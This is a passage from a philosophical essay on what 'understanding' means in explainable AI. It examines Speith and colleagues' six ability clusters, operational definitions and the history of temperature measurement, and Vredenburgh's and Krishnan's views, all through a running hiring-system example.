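Speith and colleagues' list would not have this effect, because it includes the ability to assess an output as well as to predict it. They arrived at a broad list partly by considering what April, the manager and the developer would each need. This suggests a way to make the reply to Strawson credible. A researcher who claims to have kept to the subject should say what she wants the concept for, and people who rely on the concept should be able to object that she has left out something they need, though nobody has the final word.

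People may still want incompatible things from a concept. Veit and Browning (2026) discuss this problem in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*. Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing and improving concepts, and explication is one form of it. Veit and Browning distinguish two kinds by their aims. In naturalist engineering, the aim is to satisfy scientific standards such as measurability and explanatory power, while in moral engineering it is to promote moral, social and political goods such as rights, wellbeing and justice. The procedure is the same in both, but a concept that does well by one set of standards may do badly by the other.

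One of their examples is animal welfare. For scientific purposes, they want a concept of welfare that scientists can measure and that isn't merely a stand-in for something more basic. For moral purposes, they want it to identify something that matters and which creatures have it. Early welfare scientists often defined welfare as bodily health and comfort, which is easy to measure. But poor health seems to matter mostly because of how the animal feels, and plants and microorganisms can also be in good or bad physical condition. Different concepts of welfare have led people to disagree about whether farmers may keep pigs in narrow crates called sow stalls, with each side believing that it was measuring welfare.

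The two purposes don't always conflict. Veit and Browning think that concepts based on an animal's experiences, or on whether it gets what it prefers, currently do best by both sets of standards, and that a single concept is better when scientific findings inform moral decisions. They are less hopeful about health. A purely biological concept of disease may be tidy, but people can misuse it to discriminate against gay and transgender people, and no single concept may be able to meet all the demands of medicine, biology and politics.

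The concept of understanding in XAI is more like the concept of animal welfare than the concept of fish. A researcher needs scores that separate good explanation methods from bad ones, and a prediction test provides them easily. April needs someone at the company to be able to tell whether her rejection was reasonable. If the company presents the manager's prediction score as proof that she can oversee the system, it is answering a moral question with a concept chosen for scientific convenience. The concept may suit both purposes, but nobody would know without checking it against each.

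### Defining a concept by a test

Researchers could avoid arguments about what a concept is for by defining it only by how they measure it. Psychologists have often been accused of doing this, and philosophers have raised four main objections to it. A moderate operationalist, who believes that scientists may sometimes define a concept by a test but don't always have to, can use Carnap's ideas to answer most of these objections.

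The first objection is that there will be too many concepts. Suppose a researcher has two tests of well-being, and people with higher incomes score higher on only one of them. If each test defines its own concept, she seems forced to say that well-being both is and isn't connected with income. The operationalist can reply that scientists drop tests that turn out to be useless and can compare the rest. They can ask ordinary people whether the questions have anything to do with well-being, or work out statistically which score on one test corresponds to a given score on the other. Researchers have compared two depression scales this way, even though one gives much more weight to bodily symptoms.

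Critics also accuse operationalists of antirealism, which here means denying that anything exists, or that we can know about it, apart from the test. But an operational definition may only express caution. For example, a psychologist in the early twentieth century might have written an intelligence test without knowing whether the scores depended on one mental skill, a cluster of skills or what people learned at school. She could define intelligence, for the time being, as whatever the test measured, without denying that something lay behind the scores or guessing what it was.

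Another worry is that the definitions will be arbitrary. If a researcher can define well-being however she likes, she can keep revising her test until it shows the connection with income she hoped for. Carnap's criteria rule out some of this, since other scientists would reject a concept with no resemblance to well-being as people normally think of it. The facts also limit her, because whether a concept yields many generalisations depends on how people behave. This answer seems right, though it depends on her colleagues being alert and having sensible standards.

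The objection about measurement is the hardest to answer. We normally say that one thermometer is more accurate than another, but if each thermometer defines its own concept, neither can be inaccurate. An operationalist can check precision, which is whether repeated measurements agree. But to check accuracy, she has to propose that her test measures something beyond itself, which means giving up operationalism about that concept.

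This matters for XAI because the people who supply a test may benefit from its results. If the manager's understanding is just her score on a quiz that the software company wrote, nobody can object that the quiz measures it badly. Speith and colleagues avoid this problem because they identify understanding with abilities rather than with test scores. Someone who passes a test by lucky guessing lacks the ability to predict, so a test can give the wrong result.

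*Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* proposes that psychologists use relational definitions instead of operational ones. A relational definition treats the concept as an unobserved quantity in a statistical model, reflected in several kinds of data, such as people's behaviour and self-reports. The model can then include an estimate of measurement error, which would make no sense if the concept were defined as the measurement. This looks like an improvement, but someone still has to decide which measurements belong in the model, and that again depends on what the concept is for.

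### Measuring temperature before there was a theory of heat

Temperature is the best-known case of something scientists measured successfully while they disagreed about its nature. Carnap described three stages: people sorted things into hot and cold by touch, then compared them as warmer or cooler, and finally assigned numbers. Pinder explains how the move to numbers meets Carnap's criteria. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers allow precise rules, temperature occurs in laws such as the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the laws are simple.

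None of this required anyone to know what heat was. In 1798 Count Rumford was still arguing against the theory that heat is a material substance. He had found that friction seemed to produce an inexhaustible supply of heat, which no substance could do, and he could only conceive of heat as some kind of motion. The NYU lecture notes that quote him also include the start of a report of Humphry Davy's experiment, in which Davy rubbed together two blocks of ice "of the temperature of 29°" to attack the same theory. Davy and his opponents could agree on the temperature of the ice while disagreeing about what the heat in it was.

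Nobody could check a thermometer against the true temperatures without already having a thermometer they could trust. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault dealt with this problem in the 1840s. Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all instruments of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they failed this test. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault could use the test without assuming anything about the nature of heat.

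The potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured their heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He felt he had to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, and later instruments showed that his converted figures were far too high. Those figures can only be too high if clay and mercury measure the same thing. Scientists were therefore assuming more than an operational definition allows, since on Bridgman's view Wedgwood had invented a new concept with its own scale.

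The theory of heat did eventually affect how people measured temperature. According to Michigan Tech course notes on the philosopher Carl Hempel, one of his criticisms of operationalism was that scientists often modify the tests they started from as they develop laws and theories, and sometimes learn that those tests were only approximately right. In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the new theory of thermodynamics to define temperature independently of how any particular substance expands. Physicists could then use the theory to correct even the air thermometer. The history of temperature therefore supports the claims that an incomplete concept can be useful and that a field may settle for one while it works on something better. But it also counts against the idea that the nature of a thing never affects how we should measure it.

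XAI researchers can reject a test of understanding for giving inconsistent results, as Regnault did with mercury thermometers, even if they don't know what understanding is. They should also expect to revise their tests later.

In other ways, understanding is less like temperature. Different types of thermometer mostly put things in the same order from cold to hot, which was a good reason to think they measured one quantity. But a developer may be better than a hiring manager at explaining how a ranking system works and worse at judging its rankings, so it isn't clear that there is a single quantity to measure. People also learn from tests and get tired of them. A thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it is put in, but physicists know how to correct for this. Nobody has a comparable way to work out how much a manager learned about the system from the quiz itself.

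Temperature also proved useful because it appeared in simple laws. XAI's closest equivalent is the proposed chain from explanations through understanding to desiderata, which researchers have only begun to test. When early scientists used a poor thermometer, they usually got a wrong number that somebody could correct later. But if a company uses a poor test of understanding to decide who may oversee its hiring system, April could be turned down for a job long before anybody improves the test.

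## Understanding described by what a person can do

Speith and colleagues first asked what XAI researchers need from a concept of understanding. They arrived at four requirements and argued that describing understanding in terms of abilities meets all four to a high degree. On their proposal, someone who understands some aspect of an AI system typically has one or more of six kinds of ability with regard to it: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Other things being equal, a person who has one of these abilities to a higher degree also understands that aspect better.

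Because of the word "typically", the proposal is not a definition. It allows for the possibility that someone could understand a system without having the abilities, or have the abilities without understanding the system. Leue and colleagues rule out both cases by writing "if and only if", so their claim is much stronger than the one they borrowed.

### Four criteria for a useful concept

According to Speith and colleagues, a useful concept must draw on research in the disciplines that contribute to XAI, including computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. Researchers would have little reason to adopt a concept that belonged to only one of these fields. Speith and colleagues judge a concept by whether most people in the debate would find it plausible. Wide acceptance can be evidence of truth if people reached the same view independently and for good reasons. But a shared concept would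 prevent misunderstandings even if every discipline were wrong about the nature of understanding.

The concept must also be versatile, meaning that researchers can use it to distinguish the forms of understanding that different people need. A concept that only separated more understanding from less would not help them decide what to show April, the manager and the developer. Versatility concerns only the concept's use. Even if understanding turned out to be a single mental state that comes in degrees, a concept with six varieties might still be more useful for writing requirements.

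A concept of understanding is operationalisable if researchers can relate it to observable behaviour, which they need to do to compare explanation methods in experiments. Speith and colleagues say they impose this requirement for pragmatic reasons, and a true account of understanding could fail to meet it.

Finally, the concept must help specify how explanations lead to desiderata such as fairness. Here the facts do constrain the choice of concept, because being able to predict the system's rankings may or may not help someone notice discrimination. Researchers can find out whether it does without knowing whether the ability to predict is part of understanding or only a result of it.

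None of the criteria tests whether a concept correctly describes the nature of understanding. Speith and colleagues' aims don't require such a test, but without one they have no argument here against a philosopher such as Wilkenfeld, who thinks that understanding is an inner state. "Competence with AI systems" would also probably meet the last three criteria about as well as "understanding" does. Only the requirement of support across disciplines ties the concept to understanding in particular, so the case for calling it understanding depends heavily on how good that support is.

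### The six clusters

Speith and colleagues call the six kinds of ability "clusters" because each covers a range of abilities, and the right way to test for them may depend on context. They ask readers to rely on the descriptions rather than the labels.

Recognising is grasping what a piece of information means. The hiring manager needs it to see that the number beside April's name is her rank. She can then follow the system's recommendations even if she knows nothing else about it. Laypeople may be unable to do even this with some of the formats common in AI, such as correlation matrices or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

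Assessing is judging accurately when some aspect of a system is inadequate or unreasonable, or runs an unacceptable risk of being so. The manager can recognise that April came tenth without knowing whether she should have. Sometimes assessing takes only ordinary background knowledge. When an image classifier labelled a person as a gorilla, nobody needed an explanation to see that it was wrong. Unfairness is usually harder to spot, and a person may need to know something about how the system reached its output.

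Predicting means anticipating, at least roughly, what a system will do with a given input. A person has this ability only if she is reliably right. Predicting differs from assessing because a person can notice a bad ranking without having been able to predict it. It also depends more on experience with the particular system than assessing does. A careers consultant who has seen how the system treated many earlier applicants may be able to tell April that she will do well at a company that uses it, without knowing what causes its rankings. In practice, though, accurate prediction often takes some insight into how the system works.

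Intervening is acting on a system to achieve a goal. It requires reasoning backwards from a desired outcome to the changes that would produce it, whereas predicting means reasoning forwards from given conditions to their likely consequences. A person can intervene by changing what goes into the system, as April does if she rewrites her application to include information she knows to be influential. A person can also change the system itself. For example, a developer might alter it so that a better test score never lowers an applicant's rank. These seem to be rather different abilities, and the developer's takes far more technical knowledge.

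Explaining is giving causal information about an event, or describing how something works in terms of its parts and their interactions. Suppose the ranking system is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a branching series of questions. You can partly explain April's rank by pointing to her level of education. A complete explanation must describe all the questions, their order, and how they combine to produce a ranking, though it could leave out how the computer implements them in machine language. A person may be able to intervene in the system without being able to put what she knows into words, or be able to explain it without having the technical skill to change it.

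Designing a system means specifying which components it needs, how to organise them, and how they work together to meet requirements such as accuracy and fairness. A developer who adjusts a few values in an existing system is intervening, not designing. The boundary between explaining and designing is less sharp, since a complete explanation of a system's components and interactions is essentially a design for it. Training a deep neural network doesn't count as designing, because the people who train it do not specify how it works. So a company could build and sell a hiring system that none of its staff could design. This seems to be the right result for an opaque system, though it sounds odd.

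Leue and colleagues, who did not define the clusters themselves, tried to use them to work out what makes an explanation understandable. They placed comprehending how information is presented in the recognising cluster, but could place interpreting its content only somewhere between assessing and designing, a range that covers five of the six clusters. This is a single attempt, and the difficulty may lie partly in their notion of interpreting, but it suggests that engineers will need more precise descriptions of the clusters before they can write requirements with these labels.

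### Why the order is only a tendency

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid according to how demanding the abilities tend to be. Recognising is at the bottom, followed by assessing and then predicting. Intervening and explaining share the next level, and designing is at the top.

Speith and colleagues took the idea of a hierarchy partly from education. Bloom's taxonomy, published in 1956, classifies what teachers intend students to learn. Krathwohl (2002) recounts in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that educators assumed the taxonomy's six categories formed a cumulative hierarchy, in which students have to master each category before the next. Speith and colleagues do not claim that their pyramid is cumulative in this way, and it would be wrong to claim that it is.

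How hard an ability is to exercise depends on what it is applied to. It may be easier to assess whether the system used April's gender in ranking her than whether it is fair to applicants overall. Explaining one output of a small decision tree could be easier than either.

People can also have an ability higher in the pyramid and lack one below it. The developer who knows the software but not the job can explain April's rank but cannot assess it. Chen (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, gives a more general reason to expect cases like this. Chen distinguishes three things a person may grasp: where the model draws the line between one output and another, where the correct line is, and where the model makes errors. Chen argues that if we assume nothing about people's own intuitions, explanations may help them grasp the model's line but cannot help them grasp the correct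 line or the errors.

In the hiring case, an explanation might therefore teach the manager to predict the rankings without making her better at noticing bad ones, unless she already has some sense of what makes a good employee. Predicting is above assessing in the pyramid, so she would have gained the supposedly more demanding ability without the other. Speith and colleagues can accept this, because they write in a footnote that explanations must always match a person's background knowledge to support the abilities.

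The disciplines they draw on don't agree about the order either. In the revised Bloom's taxonomy, evaluating is the second highest of six levels, whereas assessing is the second lowest in the pyramid. This may be partly because assessing ranges from spotting an absurd label to auditing a whole system for fairness, and only the first is easy.

This makes it hard to use the pyramid as a scale. Speith and colleagues say that the levels tend to correspond to different degrees of understanding. But if the manager can assess rankings that she can't explain, and the developer can explain rankings that he can't assess, we can't tell from their positions in the pyramid which of them understands the system better. A regulator setting requirements for people who oversee a hiring system would do better to name the abilities they need than to ask for "level four understanding" from everyone. Speith and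 colleagues seem to agree, since they say that explanation methods should support whatever form of understanding the desideratum requires, rather than always aim for the top of the pyramid.

### Who needs which ability

The table shows which abilities Speith and colleagues assign to the people in the hiring case. "Epistemic" refers to whether a person can tell that a desideratum is met, and "substantial" refers to whether it is met.

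| Person | Goal | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Basic use of the system | Recognise that the output gives April's rank |
| Consultant | Good advice on where April should apply | Predict roughly how the system will rank her |
| April | Fairness (epistemic): finding out whether she was a victim of discrimination | Assess what led to her rejection, in particular any influence of protected attributes such as gender |
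| Sam | Fairness (epistemic): finding out whether the system is fair overall | Assess statistical properties of the outputs, and predict that they will keep meeting the chosen standard |
| Developer | Fairness (substantial): repairing an unfair system | Intervene on how the system processes information |
| April | Agency: getting an interview under the company's rules | Predict whether the company will invite her and, after a rejection, intervene by changing what she submits |
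| April | Accountability: challenging a bad decision | Assess whether the rejection was appropriate |
| Manager | Accountability: answering April's challenge | Explain to April why the company rejected her |

The developer's row could be more demanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects opaque models for high-stakes decisions because it is hard to determine whether they decide fairly, and she prefers models that people can follow from the start. If she is right that high-stakes decisions require such models, the developer has to be able to design the system, not just adjust it.

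The consultant and Sam need to predict different things. The consultant has to estimate the rank of one applicant, while Sam has to anticipate a statistical pattern across many applicants and may have no idea where April will rank. A good score on a test of the consultant's ability would therefore be little evidence that Sam can do his job. The clusters are only umbrella terms, so "the auditor must be able to predict the system's behaviour" is too vague to be a requirement.

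The table does address misunderstandings between disciplines. A lawyer can see from it, without any theory of understanding, that predicting rankings isn't the ability April needs to contest her rejection.

It is less clear how much we can learn from the table about the link between understanding and fairness. Speith and colleagues write that April and Sam achieve epistemic satisfaction simply by gaining the abilities they need. But being able to assess whether her gender affected the result is more or less the same as being able to tell whether the company discriminated against her. The link follows from how they describe the ability, so no experiment could have refuted it. Experiments can still test whether a given explanation provides the ability.

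The link to substantial satisfaction is looser. A developer who can repair the system may not have time, or a manager may tell him to leave it alone. His ability makes fairness possible, but someone still has to decide to use it.

### Informed self-advocacy

The rows on agency and accountability come from a desideratum that a philosopher, Vredenburgh (2021), had already described in terms of abilities. In *The Right to Explanation*, she argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them and that they can't realistically avoid, because they need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy. This consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to make your interests and values known to the people who decide. Agency is the ability to find your way through a system of rules to achieve your goals. Accountability is the ability to hold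 decision-makers responsible for past mistakes or unfairness.

Speith and colleagues translate agency into the ability to predict and intervene. If April can predict whether the company will interview her, she can decide whether to apply. If it rejects her, she needs to know what she could change before the next hiring round. A counterfactual statement might help, such as "another year of experience would have been enough." They translate accountability into April's ability to assess the rejection and the manager's ability to explain it. April might learn which parts of her application counted against her, but the manager may also have to tell her why it was reasonable to count them.

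A real case that Vredenburgh discusses shows why that last part matters. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the US agency that enforces equal employment opportunity. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they have no lawyer in the family and cannot tell from a piece of evidence that something has gone wrong. In the vocabulary of the clusters, Behm could recognise his result, but somebody also had to be able to assess it.

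The translation into clusters is good, but it leaves out representation, which Speith and colleagues set aside because they consider it unrelated to developing or evaluating an AI system. Vredenburgh argues that representation also requires explanations. People can't comment usefully on a proposed rule until they know what it is and the main reasons for it. If the company asked its staff how much weight the ranking should give to test scores, the staff would need to be able to assess the proposal. The assessing cluster could cover this, so the omission is easy to repair.

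The difference over agency is more serious. Vredenburgh wants people to have general causal information about people, such as what applicants usually have to do to become qualified, rather than counterfactuals about which inputs would have changed a model's output. One of her reasons is that people who know only a system's shortcuts may game it. Suppose April discovers that a certain phrase in her résumé would raise her rank. If she adds it, she has successfully intervened on the system, just as she would have by acquiring a skill that the job requires. Speith and colleagues mention both tailoring an application and acquiring skills. An employer would certainly want to distinguish the two, but nothing in the cluster does so.

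Vredenburgh also argues that people should not have to do all this alone, but should have access to free experts and advocates who would help them much as caseworkers help people deal with the welfare system. With a good advocate, April might hold the company to account even if she could not assess her rejection at all. A requirement defined in terms of abilities should therefore specify whether April herself must have the ability or whether someone on her side can have it instead. The table uses the first version, though the second would often cost less and be kinder.

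Vredenburgh says that Behm's case doesn't show that companies owe every rejected applicant an explanation, and she takes no position on exactly what fairness requires of employers.

### How much the agreement between disciplines proves

Speith and colleagues review how several fields describe or measure understanding, to show that their concept has support across disciplines. Philosophers usually describe "grasping" as a set of abilities, such as those Hills lists or the ability to answer what-if questions. Cognitive psychologists have measured understanding by asking people to generalise about categories of objects or to draw diagrams that explain how everyday devices work. Researchers who study how people operate machines use the concept of situation awareness, which involves perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, then comprehending what they mean, then predicting what will happen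 next. In AI research, Thórisson and colleagues associate understanding a phenomenon with being able to predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it.

The lists overlap a lot, and many include explaining, generalising and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Speith and colleagues conclude that an account based on abilities is well suited to unifying XAI research. They attribute the remaining differences between the lists to context, and so propose a list tailored to AI systems.

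The agreement may also exist because abilities are easy to test. Anyone who has to measure understanding needs something observable to score, whatever understanding really is. Bloom's taxonomy is an example. Krathwohl reports that the group behind it wanted to help universities exchange exam questions. Benjamin Bloom, who worked for the University of Chicago's board of examinations, hoped that a shared bank of questions would make the annual exams less work to prepare, and he enlisted measurement specialists to help. It is not surprising that such a group classified educational goals by what students can do. The psychologists were also choosing measures, and Thórisson and colleagues were looking for a practical way to test the understanding of any intelligent agent.

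The taxonomy also gives less support than it appears to. In the revised version, "understanding" names only one of the six levels, above remembering and below applying. Educators who use the word this way would say that a student who designs an experiment is doing more than understanding it. They agree with Speith and colleagues that these abilities matter in education, but not that all of them are forms of understanding.

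Philosophers provide better evidence because they don't have to test students. If they also describe understanding in terms of abilities, ease of testing can't be the whole explanation. But their agreement is fairly limited, since they dispute whether the abilities constitute understanding or only result from it. Even those who favour a practical account can disagree about its details. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that this kind of understanding requires skills rather than abilities, because skills are specific to a task, can be learned and are partly under our control.

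*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier 2023) also draws on computer science, psychology and philosophy, along with linguistics and sociology, but reaches a different conclusion from Speith and colleagues. It distinguishes two types of understanding that an explanation can produce. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something, and comprehension is "knowing that". Both range from shallow to deep. On this scheme, abilities are only one of the two things explanations are for. Speith and colleagues could reply that people show comprehension by recognising and explaining things, which are abilities. That may be true, but a researcher who had already decided that abilities were the common element would be likely to interpret comprehension this way.

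So the agreement is good evidence that abilities usually accompany understanding, but weak evidence that understanding consists in them. This does little harm to Speith and colleagues' purpose, because lawyers and computer scientists can use the same vocabulary whatever the reason it suits them both. But if the disciplines agree largely because abilities are easy to test, then support across disciplines and operationalisability are to a large extent the same point in the proposal's favour. The proposal's claim to be about understanding, and not just about competence with AI systems, would then rest mostly on the support it gets from philosophers.

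## The argument for settling for usefulness

Speith and colleagues never write out their case for a merely useful concept of understanding as a formal argument, but the steps are easy to reconstruct:

1. XAI gives understanding a role, which is to connect explanations with desiderata such as fairness.
2. Whatever fills that role well is good enough for XAI.
3. Abilities fill it well.
4. So XAI does not need a metaphysical definition of understanding.

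They come closest to stating the conclusion near the end of their paper, while answering the objection that people can have the right abilities without understanding anything. They deny that this happens in the usual examples, but admit that a philosopher with a demanding account of understanding might regard even a reliable test of abilities as only a fallible sign of it. There they say they are not offering a metaphysical definition, and call abilities "the most suitable candidate" for the role. In their conclusion they hope that their work could inform a formal definition later, so they think XAI can go ahead without one but don't object to someone finding one.

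Abilities could be the most suitable candidate and still fall short of what premise 3 requires, since the best candidate for a role may still fill it badly. To support premise 3, Speith and colleagues rely on their four criteria, which they say abilities meet to a high degree. But only one of the four, the link to desiderata, directly concerns the role in premise 1.

### Could XAI drop the concept?

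Maya Krishnan doubts that XAI should give understanding this role. In *Against Interpretability* (2020) she discusses "interpretability", which is roughly how well people can understand an algorithm, and Speith and colleagues take her argument to cover understanding too. She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of what they mean, nobody can judge whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that researchers who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, because people often want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to reach that goal.

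Suppose the hiring company worries that its system ranks women too low. It could compare how the system ranks men and women with similar qualifications, find a gap, and switch to a system without one. The company would then treat women more fairly, even though nobody there understood either system any better.

Krishnan's position is less radical than it can be made to sound. Speith and colleagues report her as saying that one should pursue the desiderata directly instead of trying to characterise terms such as "understanding". She herself recommends restating the discussion in terms of those ends "where possible". Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her as writing that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on interpretability,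 say only that she goes "some way" towards giving up the notion. Hardly anyone would object to a company checking its rankings for a gap between men and women. The dispute is about goals that people may be unable to reach without understanding something.

Speith and colleagues give two reasons for not going straight to the desiderata. One is that different desiderata require some of the same abilities. Whether April cares about fairness or about holding the company to account, she has to be able to judge whether her rejection was reasonable. A researcher who treats these as unrelated goals may solve the same problem twice. If the researcher has a name for the ability, she can look for explanations that support it and use them for both goals.

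This is a good reason to have words for abilities, but not yet a reason to call those abilities forms of understanding. Krishnan could accept the whole list without using the word "understanding".

Beisbart and Räz similarly suggest that interpretability may be useful for all sorts of purposes, as money is in daily life. You can sensibly save money before you know what you will spend it on. But any euro can buy the same things, whereas the developer's understanding of the code doesn't help April. If different people need different kinds of understanding, as Speith and colleagues insist, then understanding is much less exchangeable than money.

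The other reason Speith and colleagues give is that researchers need to describe what explanations contribute without assuming that they succeed. Their discussion of trust shows why. A company can raise people's trust in its hiring system with a friendly, professional-looking but uninformative explanation. Speith and colleagues say it is ethically preferable to use explanations to increase trust only by enabling people to assess whether the system is trustworthy. A researcher who measured only trust could not tell whether an explanation had helped people make that assessment.

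Krishnan might answer that this researcher chose the wrong goal. People should want trust only in systems that deserve it, and researchers can aim at that directly. This seems right, but to trust only those systems, people still need the ability to tell good systems from bad ones, or to rely on somebody who has it. Human oversight is similar, because it depends on what the overseer can notice and do.

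The reply works less well for April. Speith and colleagues want an account of understanding that is independent of whether a desideratum is met, but in her case epistemic satisfaction is nearly the same thing as the ability to assess her rejection. Describing the ability then adds little to describing the goal, so we lose nothing by following Krishnan's advice to talk about goals.

### What scurvy suggests about going straight for the goal

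Aiming directly at a goal can also produce a solution that nobody knows how to maintain. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) illustrates the value of explanation with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the British naval surgeon James Lind showed that sailors with scurvy recovered if they ate lemons. The navy introduced a daily lemon ration for every sailor in 1797, but for more than a century afterwards the remedy kept failing and nobody could explain why.

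The navy's suppliers had been boiling the juice to preserve it or storing it in copper tubes, and West Indian limes had replaced Mediterranean lemons. All of this made the remedy much less effective. People who knew only that lemons worked had no reason to expect that boiling the juice would matter. The failures made sense once scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, and chemists could then produce it cheaply.

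The company that switched hiring systems is in a similar position to the navy. The gap between men and women has gone, but it might come back next year when different people apply, and then nobody would know where to look for the cause.

The scurvy story supports Krishnan's opponents less than they might hope. The scientists who identified vitamin C had to understand scurvy, but they did not need a concept of understanding, let alone a metaphysical definition of one. So you could accept the whole story and still agree with Krishnan that XAI researchers should stop arguing about the word.

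Speith and colleagues concede in a footnote that their position may be closer to hers than it appears, because they identify what people need to know or be able to do for a given desideratum rather than describe the metaphysical nature of understanding. They keep the word "understanding" because it is used throughout the XAI debate.

This may be their best reason. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, and a regulator enforcing this requirement can't refuse to interpret it just because philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. Some goals of XAI depend on what people can work out or do, and researchers and legislators already call this understanding.

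### Is it enough to fill a disputed role?

Premise 2 sounds almost trivial when a tool has one job. If you need a hammer for driving nails, anything that drives nails well is good enough. But people who use the word "understanding" in XAI do not all want it for the same job.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a widely discussed early paper, found that people's reasons for wanting interpretable models were "diverse and occasionally discordant". Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers only medicine and argues that opacity is a problem there insofar as it threatens two purposes, neither of which is April's: making sure that a model works for new patients, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

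Researchers also disagree about what people are supposed to understand. Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow view of XAI, on which it explains how AI models work, from a broad view, on which it may also explain the things in the world that the models make predictions about. They discuss AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures from amino acid sequences. It solved a problem that scientists had worked on for half a century, but it doesn't provide a mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do. A biologist who wanted to know why would not be satisfied by learning to predict AlphaFold2's outputs.

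Some methods serve the broad purpose but not the narrow one. Boge and Mosig describe how physicists removed certain physical information from the data given to a neural network. The network's performance collapsed, which showed that it had relied on that information, but the physicists learned nothing about how it had stored or used the information.

All six clusters are abilities with regard to an AI system, so they suit the narrow view much better. That isn't a flaw, because Speith and colleagues tailored the concept to a particular debate. But it does mean that "good enough for XAI" is too vague, since a concept could be good enough for the hiring manager and of little use to the biologist.

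Other critics deny that understanding plays the role XAI researchers give it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Millions of people take paracetamol, and doctors have trusted it for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. According to Babic and colleagues, people trust drugs because of clinical trials and because they believe the agency that approves drugs cares about patients' safety.

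To show that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

The organ example fits their claim, but it makes understanding look more valuable. Somebody who understands the algorithm can see that it deserves less trust, which is what Speith and colleagues want from the ability to assess. The paracetamol example is harder to answer, because although somebody had to be able to judge whether the trials were sound, patients can rely on that judgment without being able to make it themselves. April might likewise trust a hiring system because she trusts Sam's audit, and then the explanation that matters is the one Sam receives.

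Babic and colleagues propose aiming for justifiability instead. A system is justifiable, roughly, if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeals court, where the judge checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, rather than trying to find out what really moved him. Pedeferri reports a similar thought from Krishnan. If you ask someone why she gave an answer and she describes how her neurons were firing, she has given you a cause but not a reason.

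For many purposes this is probably the better standard, but April can't learn everything she wants to know from a justification that ignores causes. Suppose her test score really was too low for the job, but the system marked her down because she is a woman. The company could justify the rejection, but the system still discriminated against her. An auditor could detect a pattern of discrimination by comparing many applicants, but could not tell from the pattern alone whether it affected April. To find that out, someone must be able to assess what actually influenced her ranking.

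A deeper difficulty for premise 2 is that some people may want understanding for its own sake. Beisbart and Räz raise the possibility that interpretability has intrinsic value, since people often count understanding among the ultimate goals of science. If it does, a concept that picks out everyone who can do the useful things might still leave out what is valuable about understanding. They are cautious about this because scientists want to understand only phenomena they find worth studying. It is hard to think that a company's ranking software is worth understanding for its own sake, even if a protein may be.

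So the premise has to be narrowed to the claim that whatever fills a particular role well is good enough for people who want it for that role. This version is very plausible, but the conclusion must then be narrowed in the same way. Showing that abilities are good enough for contesting a rejection doesn't show that they are good enough for certifying overseers or for learning about proteins, each of which needs its own argument. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject is strongest when a researcher carries a concept from one role to another without such an argument.

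### Understanding without the abilities

Speith and colleagues discuss two ways in which abilities could fail to match understanding. A person might understand a system but lack the abilities, or have the abilities without understanding the system.

A severe stroke could leave the developer of the hiring system unable to speak, write or type, but with his mind otherwise unaffected. He could lie in hospital thinking about a flaw in the ranking procedure, yet be unable to explain the system to anybody or intervene on it. It would be very odd to say that the stroke ended his understanding of the system.

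Speith and colleagues report that Krishnan makes the corresponding objection to describing interpretability by abilities, because she considers such abilities "more plausibly a consequence of interpretability" than what it consists in. They accept that the objection carries over to understanding, since explaining normally requires language and intervening requires at least some control over one's body. They answer that although abilities may not capture the concept completely, the more relevant question is whether they specify it well enough to be useful.

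They add that in XAI the missing capacities often matter in their own right. If the manager has to answer April's challenge, an understanding of the system that the manager can't put into words doesn't help April. In such cases the desideratum requires that ability, whatever the correct theory of understanding is.

This argument is convincing for accountability, but it conflates understanding with the ability to explain. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation method by asking people to explain the system afterwards, and several do badly because they are writing in a foreign language. If she equates understanding with the ability to explain, she will conclude that the method failed and start redesigning it. But the participants may have understood the system well and needed only a translator. A useful concept of understanding should help her tell whether people who score badly need a better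 explanation or a different kind of help.

One way to repair the account is to separate working out an intervention from carrying it out. Sullivan argues that understanding consists of cognitive abilities, of the kind people exercise in ordinary factual knowledge, rather than practical ones. On this view, the developer in hospital still has these abilities, because he can work out which changes would correct the ranking and lacks only the means to make them. Speith and colleagues could adopt this view fairly easily, because they already describe intervening as depending on a kind of reasoning.

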